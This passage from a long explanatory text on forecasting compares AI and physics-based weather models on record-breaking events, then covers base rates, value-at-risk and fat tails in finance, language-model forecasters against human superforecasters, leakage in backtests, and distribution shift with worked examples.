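In the previous section's example, the forecast has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the record is 4, it will be broken on 2.3% of such days. A perfect mean forecast is always 3, so it never predicts a record. A perfect simulation draws one of the possible futures at random, so it predicts records at the right rate, 2.3% of days, but nearly always on the wrong days. Anyone who counts predicted records will prefer the simulation, even though its mean squared error over all days is twice as large (0.50 against 0.25).

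Such counts partly support the argument. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who wrote the other reply, found 1,096 wind records in FuXi's two-day forecasts for 2020 but only 38 in its ten-day forecasts. HRES had over 4,400 at both lead times. There is no obvious reason for a cap set by the training data to tighten with lead time, whereas an average over more varied futures does become flatter. However, Pangu-Weather's count rose slightly between the same lead times, from 1,344 to 1,452.

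The argument explains the errors on observed records less well. In the example, record-breaking days average about 4.2. The mean forecast for those days is 3, and the perfect simulation also averages 3, because the luck that raised the real temperature doesn't affect the simulated one. Both fall short by the same amount on average, but the simulation has the larger squared error, so a perfect single simulation would have lost to a perfect mean forecast on records too.

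Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own set of simulations on more than 80% of the heat records in 2022. They attribute this to the fact that a single run doesn't shrink towards the mean. But a typical run would be above the average on only about half of those records, so something else must raise HRES's forecasts. Two likely reasons are that HRES used a finer grid than the other simulations that year, and the choice of dataset that researchers use to score it.

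*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, by Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), compares learned and physics-based forecasts by converting each model's single number into probabilities before scoring it. The conversion uses the relationship between forecasts and outcomes that fits best. Both replies report that, after this step, learned forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES forecasts did. Because the method fits the relationship to the same cases that it scores, the conversion would probably improve forecasts of future weather less.

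### Two versions of the truth

No dataset gives the exact temperature everywhere on Earth, so researchers evaluate forecasts against estimates. Besides ERA5, they use HRES-fc0, the estimate of the current atmosphere from which each HRES forecast starts. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of evaluating the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same dataset. They also varied the dataset used to define a record. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in °C) of two-day forecasts for heat records.

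| | ERA5 for records and errors | ERA5 for records, HRES-fc0 for errors | HRES-fc0 for records and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.90 |

HRES ranks worst of the four against ERA5 and best against HRES-fc0, although its forecasts are the same in both comparisons. If ERA5 defines the records and each model is scored against its usual reference, HRES scores 0.87 and GraphCast 1.42. This comparison favours HRES, because some cases count as records only because of errors in ERA5, and those errors worsen only the learned models' scores.

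The same reversal occurs for cold records but not for wind records. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records, regardless of which dataset was used to define the records or to calculate the errors. When ERA5 was used for both, the HRES error was 1.35 metres per second, compared with 1.50 to 1.60 for the learned models.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated both objections and ran a check for each. In the first, they scored all the forecasts against HRES-fc0 and used the operational version of GraphCast, which Google had trained further on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. HRES still did better on records. In the second, they kept only the cases in which HRES and this version of GraphCast both forecast a record, so the selection did not depend on the outcome. HRES again had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases. This selection even puts a single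 simulation like HRES at a disadvantage, because it sometimes forecasts a record by chance.

Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check with the ordinary GraphCast on 1,716 cases of forecast heat records. GraphCast had the smaller error when ERA5 was the reference (1.07°C against 1.31°C for HRES), but HRES did when HRES-fc0 was the reference (0.90°C against 1.09°C for GraphCast). So the result still depends on the reference when cases are selected by forecast. But neither reply repeated the check with the GraphCast trained on HRES-fc0. That check remains the best evidence that HRES gave better single-number forecasts of records, though HRES-fc0 comes from the same physical model as HRES.

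### Probability forecasts for 2022

Both replies then discussed ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent different possible futures. If 5 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the ensemble gives a 10% chance of breaking it. Physics-based and learned ensembles both forecast probabilities, so researchers can compare them directly.

Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used 1979–2017 as the baseline for records and scored every day, including days without a record. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

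During the European heatwave of July 2022, for example, every member of the physics ensemble forecast a lower temperature than London reached on 19 July, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while GenCast still gave values near that temperature a substantial probability. In Brussels, the learned models initially forecast temperatures that were too high.

Weather services usually correct an ensemble's average and spread using past errors before issuing a forecast. A simple correction cut the share of records missed by every member of the physics ensemble to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Most of the gap in missed records was therefore due to a correctable fault in the raw ensemble. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's, so WeatherNext 2 still scored about 12% better than the corrected physics forecast.

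These scores use HRES-fc0 as the reference. With ERA5 instead, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, although the learned ensembles still did better at some other lead times. Most records appear in only one of the two datasets. ERA5 has 622,799 for 2022 and HRES-fc0 has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both.

Weather stations provide a third reference. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's lead on records was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. About half of the station records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, while 62–63% exceeded every member of the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a station measures one spot, while a forecast describes a grid cell about 28 km wide. The station results support a real advantage for the learned models, but a smaller one than the 24% figure.

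Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the record. They tested four learned ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast) using records from 1979–2021. Their main measure was the threshold-weighted score from the previous section, with the threshold set at the local record.

In their example, the record is 40°C and the forecast is 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. The penalty is 0.23 if the temperature reaches 41°C and 1.45 if it reaches 43°C. If the day sets no record, the penalty for the false alarm is 0.60, however cool the day is.

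Measured against ERA5, all four learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. At two days, their scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, they were only 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold.

For heat, the learned models' lead over the physics ensemble grew when the threshold was raised above the record. At two standard deviations above it, based on the year-to-year variation in a month's maximum, their two-day scores were 55–62% better. They gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms, since the physics ensemble forecast such temperatures about eight times as often as they occurred, so the result is little evidence of how well they warn of extreme heat. Only 28 observations went that far beyond the record, and on those WeatherNext 2's ordinary, unweighted score was 18% worse than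 the physics ensemble's.

The cold results are better evidence of skill at forecasting temperatures beyond past records. On 203 observations that were equally far below the old records, the average penalty was 0.38 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.74 for the physics ensemble. Many of these observations may come from the same few cold spells, in which case the sample has far fewer than 203 independent observations.

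The replies differ on what is wrong with the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues report that it gave heat records too little probability, with about 1.5 times as many occurring as it forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it gave the most extreme records far too much probability. Their study used a different reference, a coarser grid and more extreme thresholds, so the results don't contradict each other. But both studies define records using ERA5, and the physics ensemble has a slightly different climate. Its forecasts may therefore exceed ERA5 records too easily in some places and not easily enough in others, and part of the learned models' lead may come from that mismatch.

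Training periods also affect how to interpret the results. Wessel and colleagues counted records against 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, so its training data might include a hotter day at the same place in 2019. The small GenCast is less affected because its training data ended in 2018. It still beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records in 2022 when ERA5 was the reference. When HRES-fc0 was the reference, it generally did worse than the physics ensemble on heat at the record threshold.

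### Wind, cyclones and rain

The results for wind are less favourable to learned models. Two days ahead, three of the four learned ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics ensemble on wind records, but the small GenCast scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of it throughout.

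Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a similar split for tropical cyclones. The model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm position better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But that model and GenCast underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0. All three are ensembles, so the difference between a mean and a single simulation can't explain the weak winds.

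A fault in the training data may explain these errors. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, and both learned models trained on it first. Further training on HRES-fc0 didn't remove the bias. If this is the cause, the models have reproduced a bias in their data, and more of the same data wouldn't help, even if it contained many more cyclones.

There is even less evidence on record rainfall. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases, and neither reply tested it. The studies that Messori and colleagues review give mixed results for heavy rain. In one comparison over China, a version of FuXi with finer detail beat HRES, but every model, including HRES, underestimated the most intense rainfall.

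Messori and colleagues conclude from 73 studies that physics-based models keep their advantage on record-breaking events, though they call the evidence narrow. Their formal review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it omits preprints such as the October replies. For heat and cold, those replies are strong evidence against the prediction that probability forecasts would fail in the same way. The review's conclusion holds better for wind strength, where HRES had smaller errors on observed records under either reference.

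None of the tests on records shows how learned models handle weather that is unprecedented everywhere. An afternoon of 40°C was unprecedented in London in 2022 but is ordinary in Seville, so a model trained on the whole globe has many such afternoons in its training data. FourCastNet also applied what it had learned from one ocean to another, but it failed when its training data had no examples from any ocean. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such a limit, and they suggest removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the newer models. That would take a lot of computing. Each of the 25 FourCastNet models took about a week to train on four graphics processors, and Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes much less computing to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

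## Single events in politics and finance

Someone forecasting a coup, an election upset or a market panic has few comparable cases to learn from and no equations like those of physics. Weather models have decades of global records, and their physical equations still hold in conditions the records don't cover. *Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future*, an essay on forecasting machines, argues that the successful ones rely on things that recur, such as planetary orbits or queues at a bottleneck, and that human decisions can break a pattern at any time. A forecaster can still count how similar events turned out, but must first decide which events are similar.

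### The reference class problem

In autumn 2020, Donald Trump was standing for re-election as president of the United States. An obvious starting point for a forecast is the base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in a win. Trump belonged to all three of these classes:

| Presidents standing for election while in office, 1948–2012 | Cases | Wins | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 8 | 73% |
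| Party had held the White House for one term | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Recession before the vote, in the election year or the year before | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The data don't determine which class is right, which is known as the reference class problem. Small changes in a class's definition can also change its base rate. If the period for recessions starts two months earlier, the last class gains Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan, who both won, and its base rate rises from 0% to 40%.

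A narrower class excludes cases that differ from the event in ways that may matter, but it leaves fewer cases to count. No wins in three cases is compatible with any chance of winning up to 63%, by the method used earlier for floods. The narrowest class contains only the 2020 election, so it has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A statistical model doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing its inputs means choosing what counts as similar. Trump's loss doesn't prove that 0% was the right forecast or that 73% was wrong.

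### What one outcome can prove

Suppose an analyst gives an event a 1% chance and a critic gives it 3%. Neither outcome would settle who is right. If the event happens, the odds that the critic is right triple (0.03/0.01 = 3). If it doesn't, they fall by only about 2% (0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98).

Many forecasts can settle whether the chance is 1% or the critic's 3%. Out of 260 events, two or three should happen if each has a 1% chance, and about eight if each has a 3% chance. If we side with the critic when at least six happen, we will wrongly reject a true 1% about 5% of the time and detect a true 3% about 79% of the time. Raising that 79% to 95% takes more than 500 forecasts. The events also have to be independent, so 260 forecasts about the same war would not work. Presidential elections are further apart, but at one every four years, 260 of them would take over a thousand years.

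A single outcome is much stronger evidence against a forecast when the forecast gave it almost no chance. If a model gives an event a chance of one in a billion and the event happens, a rival model that gave it a much higher chance becomes more likely to be correct, even if the rival seemed only slightly plausible before. Financial risk models have produced such forecasts.

### Value-at-risk and August 2007

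Banks and funds often summarise their risk as value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss that they should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. The simplest version, which *The Origin of Fat Tails* (2013) describes, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of past returns and assumes that returns follow a normal distribution:

$$\text{VaR}_{99\%} = 2.33\,\sigma - \mu$$

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) gives a mean of 0.031% and a standard deviation of 1.187% for daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022. If returns follow a normal distribution, the 99% value at risk (VaR) is about 2.7%, so an investor with $100 million in the index should lose more than $2.7 million on about one day in 100. The worst day in the data had a logarithmic return of −13.8%, which is 11.7 standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, a day that bad should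 occur less than once in 10²⁸ years.

Even a correct VaR doesn't limit the size of the losses beyond it. A portfolio that earns $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $1 billion on the other loses about $4 million a day on average. Its 99% VaR still shows no loss, because the chance of a loss on any given day is only 0.5%.

In August 2007, several funds that used computer models to trade shares lost more than was possible according to their models. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Press reports put one Goldman fund's loss at either 27% for the year to date or more than 30% in a single week.

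Commentators wrote that a day with a 25-standard-deviation loss should occur once in 100,000 years, but under a normal distribution a loss of only about 5.4 standard deviations is that rare. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that the correct figure for 25 standard deviations is once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. Such a loss is far more likely under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a large loss falls as a power of its size. The table compares the normal distribution with two heavy-tailed ones (Student's t) that have the same standard deviation, assuming 250 trading days a year.

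| Loss in standard deviations | Normal | Tail exponent 4 | Tail exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | once in 14,000 years | once in 4 years | once in 2.5 years |
| 10 | once in 5 × 10²⁰ years | once in 55 years | once in 19 years |
| 25 | once in 10¹³⁵ years | once in 2,100 years | once in 300 years |

With a tail exponent of 3, the event is more than 10¹³² times as likely as a normal distribution implies. It would happen once in 300 years, which a bank could reasonably plan for. Dowd and colleagues dismiss heavy tails in a footnote, arguing that even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher would make no practical difference.

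Heavy tails alone can't explain several such days in a row. If the days were independent, three in succession would occur less than once in a trillion years, even with a tail exponent of 3, so something must have linked them.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that forced selling caused quantitative funds' heavy losses on 7 and 8 August, when the market moved little. These funds bought shares they expected to do well and bet against others, so that movements of the whole market would roughly cancel out. Khandani and Lo think a large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. This would have moved prices against every fund with similar positions, causing those funds to sell too. Much of the price movement reversed on 10 August, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the recovery.

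Khandani and Lo had no access to the records of quantitative hedge funds, so in "What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against its winners. The simulation reproduced the losses of August 2007 but showed no sign of stress in the crisis of August 1998. Between those years, the strategy became steadily less profitable, more money moved into such funds, and the funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. Their past returns came from a less crowded market, so even a long record would have understated the danger.

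Forced selling also changes what "25 standard deviations" means. The models used a σ estimated from calmer periods. If the selling made typical daily moves ten times larger, a 25-sigma loss was only a 2.5-sigma loss by the new σ, and even a normal distribution produces a loss that large about once in 160 days.

### The black swan argument

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, shows in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that one extreme loss can be enough to reject the normal distribution. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event. The chance of such an event is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ under a normal distribution, but 1 in 203 under a heavy-tailed distribution of the same scale with a tail exponent of 2. The loss is therefore about 6 × 10²⁰ times more likely under the heavy-tailed distribution.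 Even someone who had given heavy tails a chance of only one in ten billion should afterwards favour them by more than ten billion to one.

Taleb popularised the term black swan for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has very large effects, and seems explicable afterwards. In finance, a few extreme days can dominate the record. The worst of the 2,013 days in the Dow data contributes about 7% of the total squared deviation used to calculate σ, so a record without such a day understates the risk. Estimates of how often larger losses occur depend on the tail exponent, which, like the shape ξ in extreme value theory, can't be estimated precisely from a handful of extreme days. Taleb concludes that people should stop relying on the probability of such events and limit the damage they could do, for example by borrowing less.

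Critics reply that many so-called black swans were the kind of event people could have foreseen. Markets had crashed in 1987, and a large hedge fund had failed in 1998. Khandani and Lo note that some academics had warned of growing risk in the hedge-fund industry before August 2007, though none had forecast when or how a shock would come. The New York Times (2009) reported that Goldman began to see signs of trouble in its risk indicators, including VaR, in December 2006, and that this helped the bank avoid the mortgage losses that hit its rivals in mid-2007.

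The Goldman case is evidence that a risk model can give a useful warning even if its probabilities for extreme losses are worthless. It doesn't weaken Taleb's advice, because a fund that expects forced selling some day, but can't predict when, still has to hold positions whose losses it could survive.

### Forecasters that read the news

The models discussed so far take numbers as inputs and learn from past cases described by the same variables. Forecasters based on language models can also read news reports, laws and speeches, and reason about what would have to happen before an event could occur. This lets them answer questions for which nobody has compiled a dataset.

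Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs simple forecasting bots. According to Metaculus, each bot gets a question, the rules for settling it, today's date and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, it writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "yes" and "no". In the prompt, Metaculus also advises the bots to give the status quo extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but it makes a forecaster slow to recognise a real break with the past.

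Commercial systems do more research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one system's forecast of whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources in five minutes, at a cost of $8, and gave a probability of 7%. Its explanation was that halving the rate would require successful vaccines against hundreds of viruses, regulatory approval and mass adoption. A second system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5–10%.

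de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, sees speed as AI's main advantage. A forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, he writes that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour and base almost every step on historical frequencies. Such a system could work out all three base rates for the 2020 election, and a dozen more, within minutes. It would still need judgment to decide how much weight each one deserves.

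### Results against skilled humans

The best comparison comes from Metaculus tournaments in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means that the bot team and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference from zero that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters were still human.

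ForecastBench, another live benchmark, has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern novel, one-off events. However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

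Another weakness of the market questions is that a system can score well by copying the market price, which already contains the judgment of many people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the dispute, but the figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute itself.

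These results count against the view that machines can't forecast human decisions. It is still unclear whether AI will become much better at forecasting than skilled people. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans on geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. Parity in 2026 is consistent with that prediction, but also with AI being about to overtake people.

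### Unlikely events and leaked answers

Average scores are a poor measure of skill on unlikely events. If the true chance is 3%, a forecast of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the earlier gap between the best language models and superforecasters at 0.017, about 40 times as much. Tests can also consist mostly of questions from outside politics and finance. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 1,367 live events, of which 76% were sports results.

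The two commercial systems gave Astral Codex Ten probabilities of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by monitoring data centres. By the same reasoning, it would take roughly 600 independent questions like this one to show which system was more accurate.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o directly on rare events, using 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of them, so it was right 96% of the time but missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model with eleven numerical inputs caught all five. Its reported score implies that it also raised 17 false alarms, so 5 of its 22 alarms were correct. The test shows that a model can have a great deal of information about a country and still fail to use the warning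 signs in recent data. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and five events are very few, so the result can't be carried over to the systems that matched professionals in 2026.

Researchers could test models on many more rare events by asking about the past, but information about the outcomes can leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes several ways this happens. A model's training data may include events from after its stated cutoff. A search engine limited to earlier dates may return pages updated later, or rank old pages by what became important afterwards. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, though it became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

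The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model only on questions that have already been settled, including whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. The answer must be no, because a yes could not be settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had this type of flaw. Questions written from old news reports also favour events that happened, because newspapers seldom report that an event did not happen.

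Leakage is hard to measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) flagged 27.1% of 568 questions as probably leaked because three models all gave the correct answer with more than 95% confidence. Some of those questions may have been easy, and removing the flagged questions did not change the main conclusions. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work, according to research that *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites. Leakage is probably worst for famous shocks, because people write so much about them afterwards. Live questions avoid most leakage, but a tournament lasting a few months contains few shocks.

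### Human forecasters and the pace of AI

Skilled people also miss large changes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

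The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem such as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of it happening that year at only 5%.

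If an event given a 5% chance happens, that alone is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these errors aren't independent, because faster progress in AI raises both revenue and test scores. The same forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd traces many of his errors to a choice between two trends. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, and he often forecast a rate about halfway between the old and the new. This was the reference class problem again, because the recent record was short and the longer one came mostly from a period of slower progress that had already ended.

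## How the relationships behind a forecast change

A change like the recent speed-up in AI progress can make a long record misleading. Engineers can sometimes correct a model for such a change before new outcomes arrive, depending on which part of the process has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

The probability of seeing inputs x together with an outcome y splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

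$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Each kind of shift changes one factor. Take a clinic whose model estimates, from age and symptoms, whether a patient has flu:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | More elderly patients come, but the risk at each age is the same |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Flu becomes more common, but its symptoms are the same |
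| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Possibly P(x) | The same symptoms now mean something else |

Engineers can correct for covariate shift with the same kind of weights as for simulated storms, here the new frequency of a case's inputs divided by the old one:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

The weighted average loss on the old cases is then an unbiased estimate of the average loss on new ones, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) explains. If 90 of 100 training patients were under 65 but only half of the new patients are, each younger training patient gets a weight of 0.56 and each older one a weight of 5. The ten older patients then carry half the total weight, and the sample is about as informative as 36 unweighted patients. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that reweighting can be unstable in finite samples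 for this kind of reason. Weights can't help with a group missing from the training data, such as children, and they aren't needed if the model already forecasts correctly at every age.

Engineers can check the weights without any new outcomes. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) does this by testing whether the reweighted old inputs match new inputs as they arrive. The method has to assume that the risk at each age has stayed the same, which a good match doesn't show.

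Label shift changes P(y given x) too, but Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it. If 5% of patients have flu, it flags 13.5% of everyone. One winter it flags 24%. If flu still causes the same symptoms, the new share of patients with flu, π, follows from

$$0.24 = 0.80\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = 0.20$$

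The chance that a flagged patient has flu has therefore risen from 30% to 67%, and the clinic has worked this out without laboratory tests.

But a new virus with the same symptoms could also raise the flagged share to 24% while flu stays at 5%. The chance that a flagged patient has flu would then fall to 17%. The inputs can be identical in both winters, so the clinic cannot use them to work out which one it is in. Laboratory tests on 20 flagged patients would probably distinguish the two, because about 13 would be positive in the first case and three in the second. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) makes the general point that correction is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new data are related.

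### A shift in the mean

Economists have studied concept shift for decades because their models often break down when an economy changes. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, define forecast failure as significantly lower accuracy than the model's fit to past data would suggest. They argue that the most harmful change is a location shift, which moves the level around which a series varies.

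Suppose the food shop sells an average of 100 sandwiches a day, and that a day's distance from the average is usually 80% of the previous day's. Its model is

$$\hat y_t = 100 + 0.8\,(y_{t-1} - 100)$$

Then the office nearby sends its staff home for good, and sales drop to 60 and stay there. Leaving random variation aside, the model now forecasts 100 + 0.8 × (60 − 100) = 68 for the next day, which is always 8 too high. Its forecasts for later days are worse because they rise back toward the old average. The forecast for five days ahead is about 87.

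A forecast of "the same as last time" misses the drop by 40, as the model does, but is correct from the next day on. It recovers at once only because sales fell in one step. If sales instead drift down towards 60 by the same 80% rule, the daily figures are 92, 85.6, 80.5 and so on. "The same as last time" is then too high by 8, 6.4 and 5.1, while the model is too high by 8 every day.

Other changes do less harm. If the 0.8 became 0.5 but the average stayed at 100, the forecasts would still be right on average, because the errors after good and bad days would cancel out. In a simulated two-variable model, Clements and Hendry changed all the intercepts and feedback coefficients by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the model's random errors, but kept the long-run means fixed. The series looked almost the same as before. When they moved only the means, by three standard deviations, the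 series changed drastically.

Clements and Hendry's real example is M1, a measure of money that includes bank deposits people can spend immediately. In 1984 a new law let British banks pay interest on these deposits, which gave people a reason to hold more of them. A model whose M1 equation had been stable for almost a decade then predicted that inflation-adjusted M1 would fall, during its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes lay outside the model's 95% intervals. When they rewrote the model in terms of changes instead of levels, its forecasts were no longer biased.

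Another remedy, intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the sandwich example, this removes the bias of 8 but carries over the latest day's random variation. If this variation has a variance of σ² each day, the mean squared error goes from σ² + 64 to 2σ², so the correction helps only if σ is below 8. *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) likewise reports that intercept correction and differencing both reduce bias but double the variance of forecast errors.

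Which forecasting method does best can depend on how often forecasters start afresh. Clements and Hendry describe a comparison of forecasts from the Norwegian central bank's model with simpler ones based on recent changes. Over a single stretch of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and the forecasts that relied most on recent changes did worst. When the researchers split the same 12 quarters into three periods and made new forecasts for each, more of the forecasts started after a shift had already happened, and those that relied most on recent changes did best.

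On its first day, a location shift can look like an extreme draw from one of the heavy-tailed distributions that fit financial losses. The following days usually show which it is, because a shifted series stays near its new level, while an extreme draw is as likely to be followed by a low value as by a high one. Tests on held-back records can't detect a shift in advance. No test on British data from before 1984 could have revealed the M1 failure, because its cause was not yet in the data.

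### Causes that the series doesn't contain

The M1 model failed because it had no variable for the interest rate on the deposits themselves. Many newer forecasting models have even fewer inputs. Pretrained time-series models are trained on large collections of series from many fields, then forecast a new series, often from its past values alone. *Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models have no information about outside interventions, such as a change of policy. It cites the "Autoregressive Blindness Bound" of Xu and colleagues, which sets a minimum error for any forecast based only on history.

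A simple case shows where the minimum comes from. Let the next value depend on the history h and an outside intervention u, so that y = g(h) + bu. Even the best forecast from history then has a mean squared error of

$$b^2\, E\big[\mathrm{Var}(u \mid h)\big]$$

The minimum expected squared error depends on how much of the intervention remains unpredictable from the history. If the shop runs a half-price offer on a random 10% of days, and each offer adds 50 sales, the minimum is 50² × 0.09 = 225, which corresponds to a typical error of 15 sandwiches. If the offer comes every Friday, a forecaster can learn the pattern from the history, and the minimum is zero.

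The bound applies equally to a small model trained on one shop's sales, so it is a reason to give models more inputs rather than an argument against universal models in particular. Some pretrained models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2, already accept other variables alongside the series. A pretrained model may also recover from a location shift faster than the sandwich model, because it uses the latest values and has no fixed average of 100 built in.

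Dai and colleagues also argue against universal models on the grounds that series from different fields share no common grammar, so the same numbers can have different continuations. Their example is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could be a share price drifting upward or a machine settling towards a target of 10. But the equation they give for the machine can't produce that sequence. After 1 and 2, the equation gives 2.9, 3.7, 4.4, and a model could detect the slowdown. With enough random noise, the two series would be hard to tell apart, so a weaker version of the argument holds.

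They also give a lower limit on the data a universal model needs, and this limit grows exponentially with the length of the series. It is a worst case for series with no structure in common, and they accept that series in some fields share features such as smoothness and seasonality. They acknowledge that pretrained models are useful when a series has little history of its own, and that these models score well on public leaderboards, which they attribute partly to memorised data and leaked test answers.

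Adding the missing variable isn't always enough. Even a forecaster who expects an intervention has to estimate its effect, and past data may not show it. The interest rate on British deposits had been zero throughout the old record, so economists could estimate its effect only by assuming that people compare the interest on their deposits with what they could earn elsewhere.

### The Lucas critique

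Sometimes the people whose behaviour a model describes change that behaviour because of the intervention. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, applied this point to the models that governments used to compare policies. Such a model predicts the economy's next state from its present state y, the policy x, fixed parameters θ and random shocks ε:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

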